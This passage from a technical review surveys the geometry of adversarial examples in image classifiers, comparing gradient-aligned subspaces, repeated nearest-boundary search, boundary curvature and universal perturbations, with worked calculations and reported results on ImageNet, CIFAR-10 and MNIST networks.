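(−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1).

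Each perturbation repeats one row across all d coordinates and multiplies each entry by ε and the sign of the gradient at that coordinate. It agrees with the gradient's sign in 75% of the coordinates for k = 4 and in 55% for k = 100. Shuffling the coordinates first prevents a few large gradient entries from favouring one row. On average, each perturbation then raises the linear estimate of the loss by 1/√k as much as the fast gradient sign method does, the same factor as in the ℓ2 construction.

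The experiment used 500 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of three Inception v3 networks, with perturbation budgets of 4, 10 and 16 on a colour scale of 256 levels. The search stopped at 100 directions per image. On the naturally trained network, it found more than 50 directions for 30% of the images. If the boundary were flat, more than 50 directions would mean that the boundary was within about a seventh of the budget from the image.

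The second network had trained on one-step attacks against itself. At the two larger budgets, GAAS found no directions for about 80% of the images, but 90 or more for most of the others. GAAS depends entirely on the gradient at the original image, which was evidently misleading, so the zeros do not show that the boundary was far away. At a budget of 16, a one-step attack using the network's own gradient produced an error rate of 26.6%, while perturbations transferred from the related network Inception v4 produced 36.3%. Adding a small random step before the network's own gradient step raised the error to 64.8%.

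GAAS cannot find an adversarial direction orthogonal to the gradient, even if the decision boundary is close in that direction. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* plots an Inception network's loss along such a direction, computed on a second Inception network whose adversarial examples transfer to the first. GAAS can therefore greatly undercount adversarial directions on a network that masks its gradients.

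The third network had also trained on perturbations from other, fixed networks. Only a small fraction of its images had a large set of adversarial directions. This low count is more credible than the second network's because the third network's gradients were less misleading. Its highest error rate under transferred attacks was 34.0%, compared with 40.8% for the second network and 51.2% for the naturally trained one.

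## Orthogonal directions found by repeated nearest-boundary search

GAAS, the method of Tramèr and colleagues, derives all its directions from one gradient, so it can count a single flat boundary dozens of times. Paiton and colleagues instead find the boundary point nearest to an image, then repeat the search using only directions orthogonal to those already found. The length of each new perturbation is how far an attacker must move to reach the boundary without using any of the earlier directions.

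*The Geometry of Adversarial Subspaces* (2021), an earlier manuscript with the same lead author, reported that the boundary curves more inside subspaces of this kind than inside random subspaces of equal dimension. The 2026 paper makes the same comparison, derives its curvature formula in full, and reports measurements on CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks.

### One direction at a time

For an image x, the nth perturbation rₙ is the shortest r that meets three conditions:

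- The label changes, so label(x + r) ≠ label(x).
- r is orthogonal to r₁, …, rₙ₋₁.
- Every pixel of x + r stays within the valid range.

The first perturbation is the ordinary nearest-boundary perturbation. Each later step searches a smaller space, so in an exact search the lengths never decrease.

Paiton and colleagues run each step with Ipopt, a general-purpose optimiser that handles constraints directly. The search includes the pixel limits, so the perturbations need no clipping afterwards and stay orthogonal.

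Finding one direction can lengthen the next perturbation, as a linear classifier with three classes and three coordinates shows. Suppose that after a perturbation (a, b, c), the current class leads B by 1 − a and C by 2 − a − b. B's boundary is 1 away and C's is 2/√2, or about 1.41, so the search reaches B first, along the first coordinate. The next perturbation must be orthogonal to the first, which fixes a at 0. The lead over C is then 2 − b, so reaching C's boundary takes a perturbation of length 2 instead of 1.41, because the search can no longer use the part of C's direction that it shares with B's. Only c remains, and it affects neither lead, so the search ends with two directions.

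### The limit for a linear classifier

The example stops at two directions because it has two rival classes. In general, a linear classifier with L classes allows at most L − 1. Fawzi and colleagues derive a formula for linear classifiers in which the shortest perturbation within a subspace points along the projection of some boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Here, the projection removes the normal's components along the directions already found. Those directions also come from normals, so each new direction lies in the span of the L − 1 normals, which has at most L − 1 dimensions. Once the directions found span this space, any remaining perturbation is orthogonal to every normal and leaves every lead unchanged.

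With ten classes, the limit is nine directions. Each rival class can appear only once, because after the search reaches its boundary, no part of that boundary's normal is orthogonal to all the directions found so far.

On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for each of their 100 test images and stopped only because they had set 50 as the limit. Each image has only nine rival classes, so at least one class must account for six or more of its directions. A linear classifier would not produce that many directions for one class in an exact search without pixel limits.

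On the same kind of classifier with two classes, the gradient-aligned method GAAS finds about four times as many directions when the perturbation budget doubles. Repeated nearest-boundary search finds only one direction, whatever the budget, because that direction is the boundary's normal and no direction orthogonal to it reaches the boundary.

Small errors can weaken the linear test, though. If the first perturbation misses the normal by 10 degrees, part of the normal remains in the orthogonal subspace, and the search can reach the same flat boundary again at 1/sin 10°, or about 5.8 times the nearest distance. Pixel limits can have the same effect by forcing a perturbation away from the normal.

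A stricter test also takes the lengths of the perturbations into account. Let r be the distance to the nearest boundary, ignoring pixel limits. A single flat boundary can account for at most (ε/r)² orthogonal perturbations of length up to ε. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries between the input's class and the others, so it allows at most 9(ε/r)². Fifty orthogonal perturbations all shorter than about 2.35r would therefore rule out a linear classifier, even if the search were inexact.

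The perturbation lengths matter more than the test itself, because trained neural networks are already known to be nonlinear and almost any boundary bends somewhere. If 50 directions reached the boundary only after a large, obvious change to the image, we would learn little from them about adversarial perturbations.

### How the distance grows

Paiton and colleagues used two architectures on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. They trained one version of each naturally and another adversarially, with perturbations of size 0.5. For the curvature analysis, they used a smooth activation function because curvature requires second derivatives. The 100 test images included ten from each class.

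They report the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks at several perturbation lengths for each of the first ten directions. Those accuracies match the ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that need a longer perturbation. Dividing out the ordinary accuracy gives the share of images whose label changes within each length:

| Network and length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
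|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained, 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 12% |
| Naturally trained, 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Adversarially trained, 0.5 | 28% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Adversarially trained, 1 | 60% | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained, 2 | 97% | 94% | 85% | 81% |

On the naturally trained network, the median perturbation length is between 0.1 and 0.25 for both the first and tenth directions, so the tenth median is less than 2.5 times the first. A perturbation of length 0.25 changes a typical colour value by about one level out of 255, so even the tenth perturbation is usually far too small to see.

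Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away. The median distance is between 0.5 and 1 along the first direction and between 1 and 2 along the tenth. The first direction also stands out more, with 28% of the images changing label within 0.5 along it but only 7% along the second.

These increases are small compared with those of a two-class linear classifier, where the second distance is already infinite. But they are much larger than the increase from excluding random directions. If the boundary were flat, excluding nine random directions would lengthen the nearest perturbation by about 0.15%. The search finds directions in which the boundary is unusually close, but it is nearly as close in many others.

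The perturbations keep getting longer up to the 50th direction, though the growth slows. Their lengths were similar for the two naturally trained architectures. Among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had longer perturbations, as Paiton and colleagues expected from its higher accuracy under attack.

The length at which a person would notice or misread the change varies. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the 11th perturbation of a ship has length 1.12, and Paiton and colleagues say the result could pass for a car at first glance. A horse changed by 1.2 along its first direction is still clearly a horse. Perturbations of this network also tend to look more meaningful. For example, some of the ships it labels as cars have gained wheel-like shapes.

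### MNIST and the effect of pixel limits

Distances to the decision boundary are larger on MNIST and grow faster from one direction to the next. Paiton and colleagues used 500 digits. On the naturally trained network, a perturbation of length 2 reaches the boundary for 98% of them along the first direction but only about 15% along the fifth. On the adversarially trained network, the same length reaches it for 30% along the first and 1% along the fifth.

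The search also ran out of directions much sooner, finding fewer than 30 for more than 95% of the digits. Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the pixel values, most of which lie close to the limits of the valid range. Many of the adversarial examples they found lie in a thin strip between the decision boundary and those limits. A count on MNIST therefore depends heavily on the pixel range and the optimiser, and a count below 30 does not show that the boundary has fewer nearby directions in the unrestricted space.

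In the MNIST results, the adversarially trained network's accuracy at perturbation length 6 falls from 54.5% along the ninth direction to 40.7% along the tenth. In an exact search, the boundary cannot be closer along the tenth direction than along the ninth for any one image. The search probably found no tenth direction for some of the digits, which distorted the average by leaving a set that was easier to fool.

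Paiton and colleagues trained each MNIST network from five random seeds. The number of directions varied slightly between seeds, and the perturbation lengths for a given image varied less between seeds than between images, so they used only one seed per CIFAR-10 network. They compared only counts and lengths, so the directions themselves could still differ between seeds.

### Sampling between the directions

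Paiton and colleagues tested whether fifty short perturbations could each end in a separate thin region of another class, with no other part of that class nearby. They drew random directions uniformly within each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along them. They report that both the distances and their spread grow smoothly as the subspace gains dimensions. If the regions were thin and separate, most of the sampled directions would miss them and the distances would jump.

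To check sampling error, they drew 100 directions from one image's 50-dimensional subspace with each of ten random seeds. The ten average distances to the boundary had a mean of 0.0933 and a standard deviation of 0.0007. If the draws were independent, the standard deviation of the individual distances must be about ten times as large, or roughly 7% to 8% of the mean. The boundary was thus almost equally far away in nearly every direction sampled.

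A single flat boundary could not produce such similar distances, because many of the sampled directions would run almost parallel to it. A boundary that curves around the image at a nearly constant distance seems to fit the result much better, but the result comes from a single image.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict two older explanations, that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they result from sharp protrusions in the boundary. The sampling supports this conclusion for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, many sampled directions reach the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, including 90% of those in the six-dimensional subspaces of the naturally trained network, so these samples show how the network behaves on inputs that are not valid images.

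### Adversarial and random subspaces of equal dimension

Comparing distances to the decision boundary within the two kinds of subspace is too easy a test for the subspace built by repeated search. That subspace contains the nearest-boundary perturbation, so the distance within it equals the shortest distance in the full input space. For a random ten-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space, the √(d/m) law predicts a distance about 17.5 times as large.

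On the naturally trained ResNet-50, the median length along the tenth and last direction of the search is less than 2.5 times the median nearest distance. Along a single random line, the median distance to a flat boundary would be about 82 times the nearest distance. The figures for random subspaces are predictions, because Paiton and colleagues compare the two kinds of subspace by curvature, not distance.

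Curvature at a boundary point depends on the direction along the boundary. A cylinder, for example, is curved around its circumference and flat along its length. The principal curvatures are the extreme values and those in between, taken in mutually orthogonal directions. Paiton and colleagues compute them from the second derivatives of the difference between two class scores, then restrict the result to a chosen subspace. For ResNet-50, they used 50 images and ten directions per image.

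The boundary was more curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more so near the images than far from them. The curvature profiles of the WideResNets were largely consistent with this, although that experiment covered only ten images and eight directions.

Part of the difference follows from how the search chooses its directions. If an image lies inside a circle and the nearest point on the circle is r away, then the distance s at a right angle to that point satisfies

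curvature = 2r / (r² + s²).

Boundaries that curve strongly around the image have a smaller s than nearly flat ones, so the search is more likely to find them. The higher curvature is a real property of the boundary in those directions, but we would expect a search for nearby boundaries to find more of it than random sampling does.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier studies used incorrect curvature formulas. They test the formulas on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal 1 divided by the radius R. A formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016 has an average error of exactly 1/(nR) in n dimensions. One false zero among n otherwise correct values would produce this error, which would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions. A second formula, from work by Moosavi-Dezfooli, has far larger errors. As printed, it does not scale the gradient to length 1, but it is unclear whether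 the original code had the same fault.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

The second formula matters because the same projection appears in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018). The paper computes principal curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks, LeNet and Network in Network. Most were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative. The paper's expression for the curvature along a given direction in the boundary does give the right answer on a sphere, so the broad pattern probably holds despite the criticism.

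They then tested whether the curved directions are the vulnerable ones. They collected the most curved directions from 100 training images, kept the 200 most common, and used the subspace these span for all other images. Noise inside this subspace changed many more of LeNet's labels than noise orthogonal to it. Projecting nearest-boundary perturbations onto the subspace preserved 0.64 of their length for LeNet and 0.60 for Network in Network, compared with 0.25 for random perturbations.

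This gives a second comparison between chosen and random subspaces of equal dimension. If the boundary were flat, a projection of 0.64 would put the boundary about 1.6 times the nearest distance away within the curved subspace, compared with about 3.9 times within a random 200-dimensional subspace.

The link between curvature and vulnerability is indirect. A nearest-boundary perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, so it is orthogonal to all the curved directions at that point. The large projections therefore come from the resemblance between one image's perturbation and the curved directions of other images.

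Fawzi et al. and Paiton et al. both report a bias towards negative curvature near natural images. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017), an earlier version of the 2018 paper, used the sign of the average curvature to detect adversarial examples. On LeNet, the average curvature had one sign for 97% of original images and the opposite sign for 96% of perturbed ones. The signs differ because a perturbed image lies just across the boundary, and the same bend has the opposite sign from that side. Detection became less accurate as the perturbations grew longer, as one would expect of a local property.

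It is harder to establish from these reports which way the boundary bends, because the average curvature near original images is given as negative in the 2017 text but positive in the table beside it. Repeated search provides some independent evidence. If it reaches the same rival class at similar distances along several orthogonal directions, that class's boundary probably bends around the image.

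### Whether the curvature contradicts the √(d/m) law

Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 proof of the √(d/m) law requires the boundary to have very low curvature. In a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the curvature multiplied by the distance to the nearest boundary point must stay below about 0.002. By the circle formula, a boundary that is r away in one direction and 2.5r away at a right angle gives a product of 0.28. If a single curved boundary accounts for the short perturbations on the naturally trained ResNet-50, its product is more than 100 times the limit.

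The law can hold even when the condition fails, because a few strongly curved directions among thousands barely affect a random subspace. But fifty could have a noticeable effect. Suppose an image is at the centre of a region whose boundary is a sphere of radius r in 50 of the 3,072 dimensions and does not depend on the others. Repeated search finds exactly 50 orthogonal directions, each reaching the boundary at distance r. The law predicts a distance of about 10r in a random subspace with 31 dimensions, or 1% of the total. But an attacker can choose the best combination of the 50 curved directions, so the distance is only about √d/(√m + √50) times r, or roughly 4.4r.

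For LeNet on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues found that the average distance to the boundary within subspaces of this size was about 11 times the nearest distance. LeNet's boundary therefore does not resemble that sphere, unless their DeepFool-like search missed much nearer boundaries. Godfrey and colleagues' attacks in small sets of coordinates, which did not rely on DeepFool, also followed the predicted scaling for a naturally trained ResNet9.

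The boundaries that Paiton and colleagues examined could still agree with the law if the image is near the boundary on only one side, or if the boundary is sufficiently farther away in the later directions than in the first. Fifty flat faces at right angles to one another, each r away, would give a distance of about 8r in the same random subspace. Neither group measured both quantities on one network with a strong attack, which would settle how much curvature matters.

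Adversarial training further complicates the comparison. Paiton and colleagues find flatter boundaries after adversarial training, but the adversarially trained network in Ford and colleagues' noise experiments departed most from the flat-boundary prediction. The two results are compatible because the prediction's accuracy depends on the boundary's curvature multiplied by its distance from the image. If training moves the boundary five times farther away, the curvature must fall more than fivefold for a flat surface to become a better approximation. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also had a more even mix of rival classes near the images for eight of the ten original classes, and extra nearby classes give random noise more ways to change the label.

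### What the greedy order can miss

Repeated search takes the shortest perturbation at each step, regardless of how this affects later steps. This can make the boundary look farther away in the remaining directions than it is. Suppose two flat boundaries lie at distances of 1 and 1.05, with normals 45 degrees apart. The search takes the first normal, so its second perturbation has length 1.05/sin 45°, or about 1.48. Turning each perturbation 22.5 degrees from its own normal, away from the other, instead gives two orthogonal perturbations of lengths 1.08 and 1.14. With a budget of 1.2, the search therefore finds only one adversarial direction, although two orthogonal ones exist within that budget.

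The number of directions that repeated search finds within a budget is therefore a lower bound on the size of the largest possible set, even when every step is exact. For a flat boundary the difference can be extreme, as the comparison with GAAS shows. Determining how many orthogonal perturbations an attacker could use requires a method that optimises them together. Repeated search is better suited to measuring how much of the vulnerability remains after the worst directions are removed.

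Each direction also depends on all the earlier ones. If two boundaries are almost equally near, a tiny change in the network can reverse their order and alter every later direction. An optimiser that misses the nearest point can also alter the later directions, because it excludes the wrong direction and leaves part of the right one available. This error can lengthen one perturbation and shorten a later one, so the individual lengths are less reliable than the general trend.

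## Directions shared by many inputs

Some directions lead to a nearby boundary from many images. They fall between the directions found by repeated nearest-boundary search, which are fitted to one image, and those of a random subspace, which is chosen without using any images. The simplest example is a universal perturbation, a single vector that changes the classifier's label for most images it is added to.

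### Universal perturbations

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) look for a vector v of limited length with a high fooling rate, the share of images whose labels it changes. They go through a set of training images one by one. Whenever v doesn't change an image's label, they use DeepFool to find the shortest addition to v that would change it. They add this to v and shrink the result if it exceeds the length limit.

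They computed each vector from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. With colour values from 0 to 255, they limited the vector's norm to 2,000 in ℓ2 or 10 in ℓ∞. A vector at the ℓ2 limit is about 4% as long as an average image and changes a typical colour value by about five levels.

| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ2 | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
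| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

A useful vector can be computed from far fewer training images. For GoogLeNet, a vector computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the predicted labels of more than 30% of the validation images. Many of the vectors also transfer to other networks.

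A network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images. Their pairwise cosines were at most 0.1, so they were at least 84 degrees apart. Because there are many such perturbations, they are hard to remove by training. After VGG-F was trained further on images perturbed with ten such vectors, a newly computed vector still had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the rate was 80.0%.

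Most of the perturbed images end up with one of a few dominant labels, which helps explain how one vector can fool so many of them. With two equally common classes and a flat boundary, a single vector can change at most half of the labels, because it pushes the other half of the images deeper into their own region. With 1,000 classes, a vector that pushes every image towards the same class could change almost all of the labels, even if all the boundaries are flat.

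### The span of the boundary normals

If the boundaries near different images were oriented in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that changes most labels. For ImageNet, that noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000, ten times the ℓ2 limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the boundaries near different images must have something in common, and examined the boundary normals to find it.

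Nearest-boundary perturbations point along the normals to the decision boundary, so the perturbations for many validation images, each scaled to length 1, formed the columns of a matrix. The matrix's first singular vector is the direction with the largest sum of squared dot products with these normals. Each later singular vector has the largest such sum among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Each singular value is the square root of the corresponding sum, so the values show how many directions account for most of the normals.

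For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals to the decision boundary are parallel, so a matrix with these normals as its columns has only one singular value above zero. If the columns are random, the singular values decline slowly. For CaffeNet they fell quickly, which suggests that a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space contains most of each normal.

To test whether this subspace is useful to an attacker, they drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to compute the span.

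| Vector of length 2,000 | Fooling rate on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random, from the whole input space | 10% |
| Random, from the span of 100 singular vectors | nearly 38% |
| Computed universal perturbation | 85% |

Neither random vector was optimised, so the rise from 10% to 38% comes from the subspace alone. The further rise to 85% comes from choosing the vector's direction.

A rough calculation shows that flat boundaries could explain the 38%. A random-noise length of 20,000 implies a typical nearest distance of about 51. If the 100-dimensional span contains the whole normal, a random vector of length 2,000 from it typically moves an image about 200 towards or away from the boundary. About 40% of such vectors move the image at least 51 towards the boundary. But the same calculation predicts a rate near zero for random vectors from the whole space, instead of the measured 10%, so it leaves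 out something important, most likely images that lie unusually close to a boundary and additional rival classes.

### Correlated normals and shared curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, prove that universal perturbations exist under two models of the boundary. Both proofs draw a random vector from a shared subspace. If the vector changes each image's label with probability p, it changes a fraction p of the labels on average, so at least one vector in the subspace must change at least that fraction.

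The first model assumes that boundaries are locally flat and that their normals lie mostly in a subspace with m dimensions. Take the nearest distance as 1 for every image, and suppose that the subspace holds at least a share a of each normal's length. Then there is a vector v no longer than

√(e·m) / (δ·a), where e ≈ 2.718,

such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images.

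For m = 100, a = 1 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 165 times the nearest distance. This is conservative, since a random vector from such a subspace reaches 90% of the boundaries at about 80 times the nearest distance. A random vector from the whole ImageNet space would have to be about 3,100 times the nearest distance, which is longer by a factor of √(d/m), or about 39.

For a linear classifier with L classes, the normals span L − 1 dimensions, so the required length grows only as √(L − 1). In deep networks, the normals typically span more dimensions than there are classes, and the length needed to guarantee a change of label becomes large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore consider the flat model only a partial explanation. The flat model also lets the attacker choose the sign of v for each image, whereas a universal perturbation must use the same sign for every image.

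The second model assumes that there is a subspace S in which the boundary bends around most images, and it makes no assumption about the normals. The 2017 paper calls this bending positive curvature. For most directions v in S, the image's region must lie inside a circle of diameter 1/κ in the plane that contains v and the image's nearest-boundary perturbation. The circle touches the boundary at the point nearest the image. The constant κ is larger when the boundary bends more sharply.

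With the nearest distance again equal to 1, the circle is less than 1/√κ away at a right angle to the nearest-boundary perturbation. A direction may also point partly away from the nearest point. If the cosine of its angle with the opposite direction is c, the circle is at most c/κ + 1/√κ away. A random direction in m dimensions has a c below √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) with a probability of at least 1 − δ, which gives the length in the theorem:

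√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

For κ = 0.01, m = 50 and δ = 0.05, this is about 48 times the nearest distance. Both v and −v work in this model because the circle curves around the image on both sides.

The evidence for shared curvature comes mainly from experiments with LeNet on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the curvature at the boundary points nearest to 100 training images and took the span of the most positively curved directions. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was also positively curved within this span on average when the span had few dimensions.

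They then drew random vectors from the span, each a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of the validation images. The 2016 algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 training images instead of 100. Random vectors from the span of the normals did worse in the same test.

An 85% rate is too high for a model with one flat boundary per image, because a random vector and its opposite could not both succeed. The rate does not rule out several flat boundaries, since each image has nine rival classes and may have a boundary on more than one side. The comparison between the two spans is stronger evidence for curvature, but it covers one small network and one perturbation length. For ImageNet, the 2017 paper shows slices through CaffeNet's boundary, which curves strongly along the universal perturbation and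 is nearly flat along random directions.

The 2022 version of the paper by Dohmatob and colleagues gives an extreme case where universal perturbations exist even though the normals share no direction. In this case, the inputs of one class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that shifting all of these inputs by ε in any single direction moves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−dε²/8) of them out of the ball, where d is the input dimension. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is about 98%.

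Such a perturbation is small compared with the ball but not with the distance to the nearest boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and an average input is only about 1/3,000 of the radius from it. The perturbation is about 300 times as long as the average nearest distance, while random noise typically needs to be only about √d, or 55, times the nearest distance to cross a flat boundary. Every direction works, so there is no special shared subspace. Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, and the 2023 version leaves the result out.

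### How much of the gradient a subspace contains

Dohmatob and colleagues replace the search for a universal vector with a more general condition. They consider two-class classifiers and attack the inputs of one class. They call a subspace "adversarially viable" if projecting the gradient of the score onto it preserves at least a fraction α of the gradient's length for all but a fraction δ of inputs. Their lower bound on the fooling rate of a random subspace also applies to any viable subspace, with α in place of √(m/d).

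A random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space typically contains about √(m/d) of the gradient's length, or 32% when m = 307 and d = 3,072. A subspace built from the gradients of many inputs can contain much more. Let g be an input's gradient scaled to length 1, and let C be the average of the d × d matrix ggᵀ over the inputs. The eigenvalues of C add up to 1, and each is the average squared component of g along its eigenvector. The sum of the m largest eigenvalues, s, is therefore the average share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the span of their eigenvectors.

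The following eigenvalues are invented. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, let the five largest be 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, so that s = 0.80 for m = 5. No input can have more than its whole gradient in the span. If the average squared share is 0.80, the proportion of inputs whose gradient keeps at least a share α of its length must therefore be at least

(s − α²) / (1 − α²).

For α = 0.5, this is 0.55/0.75, or 73%, so at least 73% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in the five-dimensional subspace. If the boundaries near these inputs are flat, the distance to the boundary within the subspace is at most twice the nearest distance. In a random five-dimensional subspace, it would be about 25 times the nearest distance. A random subspace would need about 2,458 dimensions to contain 80% of the gradient's squared length.

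The first eigenvector alone has s = 0.40, which guarantees half of the gradient's length for only 20% of inputs. The perturbation can differ for each input when computing the fooling rate of a five-dimensional subspace, so a high rate does not imply that one universal vector works on most inputs.

Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradients of 1,000 inputs and used the leading eigenvector as a universal perturbation on separate test inputs. They used the same kinds of network as in their random-subspace tests. In every case, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate rose rapidly with the budget and stayed above the predicted lower bound. They report that the results also held for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for an adversarially trained LeNet, though the LeNet's fooling rate was slightly lower.

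These experiments subtract the average gradient before computing the eigenvectors, which can hide the most widely shared direction. In a linear classifier all the gradients are equal, so nothing remains after the subtraction, even though a single direction works on every input. The guarantee still holds with the smaller eigenvalues but becomes weaker.

The theory covers networks whose weights are random or stay close to their random starting values, not fully trained networks in general. The bounds plotted for the trained networks assume that the gradient does not change as the input moves, so their success there is observed rather than proven by the theorems. Attacking only one class also makes a shared direction easier to find, and Dohmatob and colleagues leave problems with more than two classes to future work.

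### Vulnerable directions that the network needs

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a network uses the shared directions to recognise ordinary images, so a defence that removes them from every image before classifying it must reduce accuracy.

A later study started from the 2017 curvature analysis but found separate directions for each class. Along the most curved directions, changing an image's component moved the class score up or down a curve of nearly the same shape, whichever image was used. On a CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting one faint pattern turned birds into frogs. Along the flattest directions, the scores hardly changed.

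Jetley and colleagues then projected images onto subspaces of increasing dimension and measured the accuracy of several networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In many cases, relatively few of the most curved directions were enough to keep nearly the original accuracy, while the same number of the flattest directions was far less useful. DeepFool, fast gradient sign and universal perturbations all had most of their length in the subspaces that supported classification. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to a subspace, the perturbations it needed were shortest in those same subspaces.

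Ordering directions by the singular values of the DeepFool perturbations gave similar results to ordering them by curvature. Both criteria seem to pick out many of the same directions, which makes it harder to choose between correlated normals and shared curvature as explanations. The two sets of directions can still span different subspaces, so this result is compatible with their different fooling rates on LeNet.

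On ImageNet, Jetley and colleagues discarded directions by shrinking each image from 227 pixels a side and enlarging it again before passing it to AlexNet. They computed DeepFool perturbations on the original network, then tested them at their original length and at ten times that length.

| Smallest size (pixels a side) | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original length | Fooling rate, ten times the length |
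|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

At the original length, the fooling rate drops sharply and then rises as the images get smaller. Part of that rise probably comes from the shrinking itself, because the rate counts any change from the original images' labels. The apparent protection mostly disappears once the perturbations are ten times as long, which is still only about 2% of the length of an average image. An attacker who accounts for the shrinking can do better still by searching only the remaining directions, where the network is as vulnerable as before.

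The experiments compare whole subspaces, and a subspace that supports classification can contain individual directions that contribute nothing to it, so the results do not prove that every vulnerable direction is necessary. But they make it unlikely that filtering out a few shared directions would protect these networks without reducing their accuracy. A defence would have to change how strongly the network responds along the directions that classification depends on, which means changing its training or architecture.

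### Directions orthogonal to the data

A direction can be vulnerable without being useful for classification if the data do not vary along it. Suppose that a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of x₁ + 10x₃, but x₃ is zero for every input, so only x₁ affects the labels of the data. An input at x₁ = 1 is 1 away from the boundary along the first coordinate but only 0.1 away along the third. All inputs share this vulnerability along the third coordinate. A classifier that ignored x₃ would give every input in the data the same label as before, and its boundary would be about ten times farther away.

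GAAS and repeated nearest-boundary search make perturbations orthogonal to each other, but not necessarily to the data. In the example, the directions (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are orthogonal to each other, but neither is orthogonal to the data. If the data leave more than one dimension unused, two directions can also both be orthogonal to the data and only a few degrees apart. The number of mutually orthogonal adversarial directions therefore does not show how many of them are orthogonal to the data.

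Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, study data that lie on a low-dimensional, possibly curved surface in a high-dimensional input space. The codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the number of surface dimensions. When it is high, many directions lead off the surface, and a classifier can label the surface correctly while mislabelling points just beside it. They also prove that training on perturbed inputs around each example can require many more examples, because small balls around the examples cover little of the space near the surface.

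*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows how ordinary training can produce this weakness. Each neuron in the first layer computes a dot product between its weights and the input. A training step changes those weights only by a combination of training inputs, so any part of the weights orthogonal to all the data keeps its random starting value. If the data span 100 of 3,072 dimensions, this orthogonal part accounts for about 97% of the squared length of a random starting weight vector.

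"Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces" proves that when the training data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, standard gradient methods produce two-layer networks with large gradients orthogonal to that subspace. Small perturbations in those directions can therefore change the label. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training, makes the networks more robust. Neither change requires the network to stop using a direction that distinguishes the classes.

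The proof concerns two-layer networks and data that lie exactly in a linear subspace, which natural images do only approximately. In the MNIST and CIFAR networks that Jetley and colleagues tested, DeepFool perturbations confined to a subspace were shortest when the images had large components in that subspace. The most vulnerable directions in those networks therefore seem to be mainly those along which the images vary, and removing them would also remove information that the networks use.

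## Classifiers on which the measures disagree

Two measures can disagree on a trained network because of the shape of its boundary or because a search went wrong. For a simple constructed classifier, we can calculate the correct value of each measure exactly.

### Three classifiers with the same nearest distance

Each of these classifiers takes 3,072 numbers as input, with no limits on their values. The nearest decision boundary in each is a distance r from the input.

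- The first has two classes, separated by one flat boundary.
- The second has 51 classes. The input's class has a flat boundary with each of its fifty rivals, all at distance r and at right angles to one another.
- The third has two classes, one of which fills a ball of radius r around the input.

A random line crosses a flat boundary at a distance of about r√d/|z|, where z is a standard normal variable. For the first classifier, the median distance is 1.48r√d, or about 82r.

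In the second classifier, the largest of fifty values of |z| determines where the line first crosses the boundary. Each value is below 2.46 with probability 0.986, so all fifty are below it about half the time. The median distance to the boundary is therefore r√d/2.46, or 22.5r. In the ball, the median distance is r, because every line reaches the boundary at that distance.

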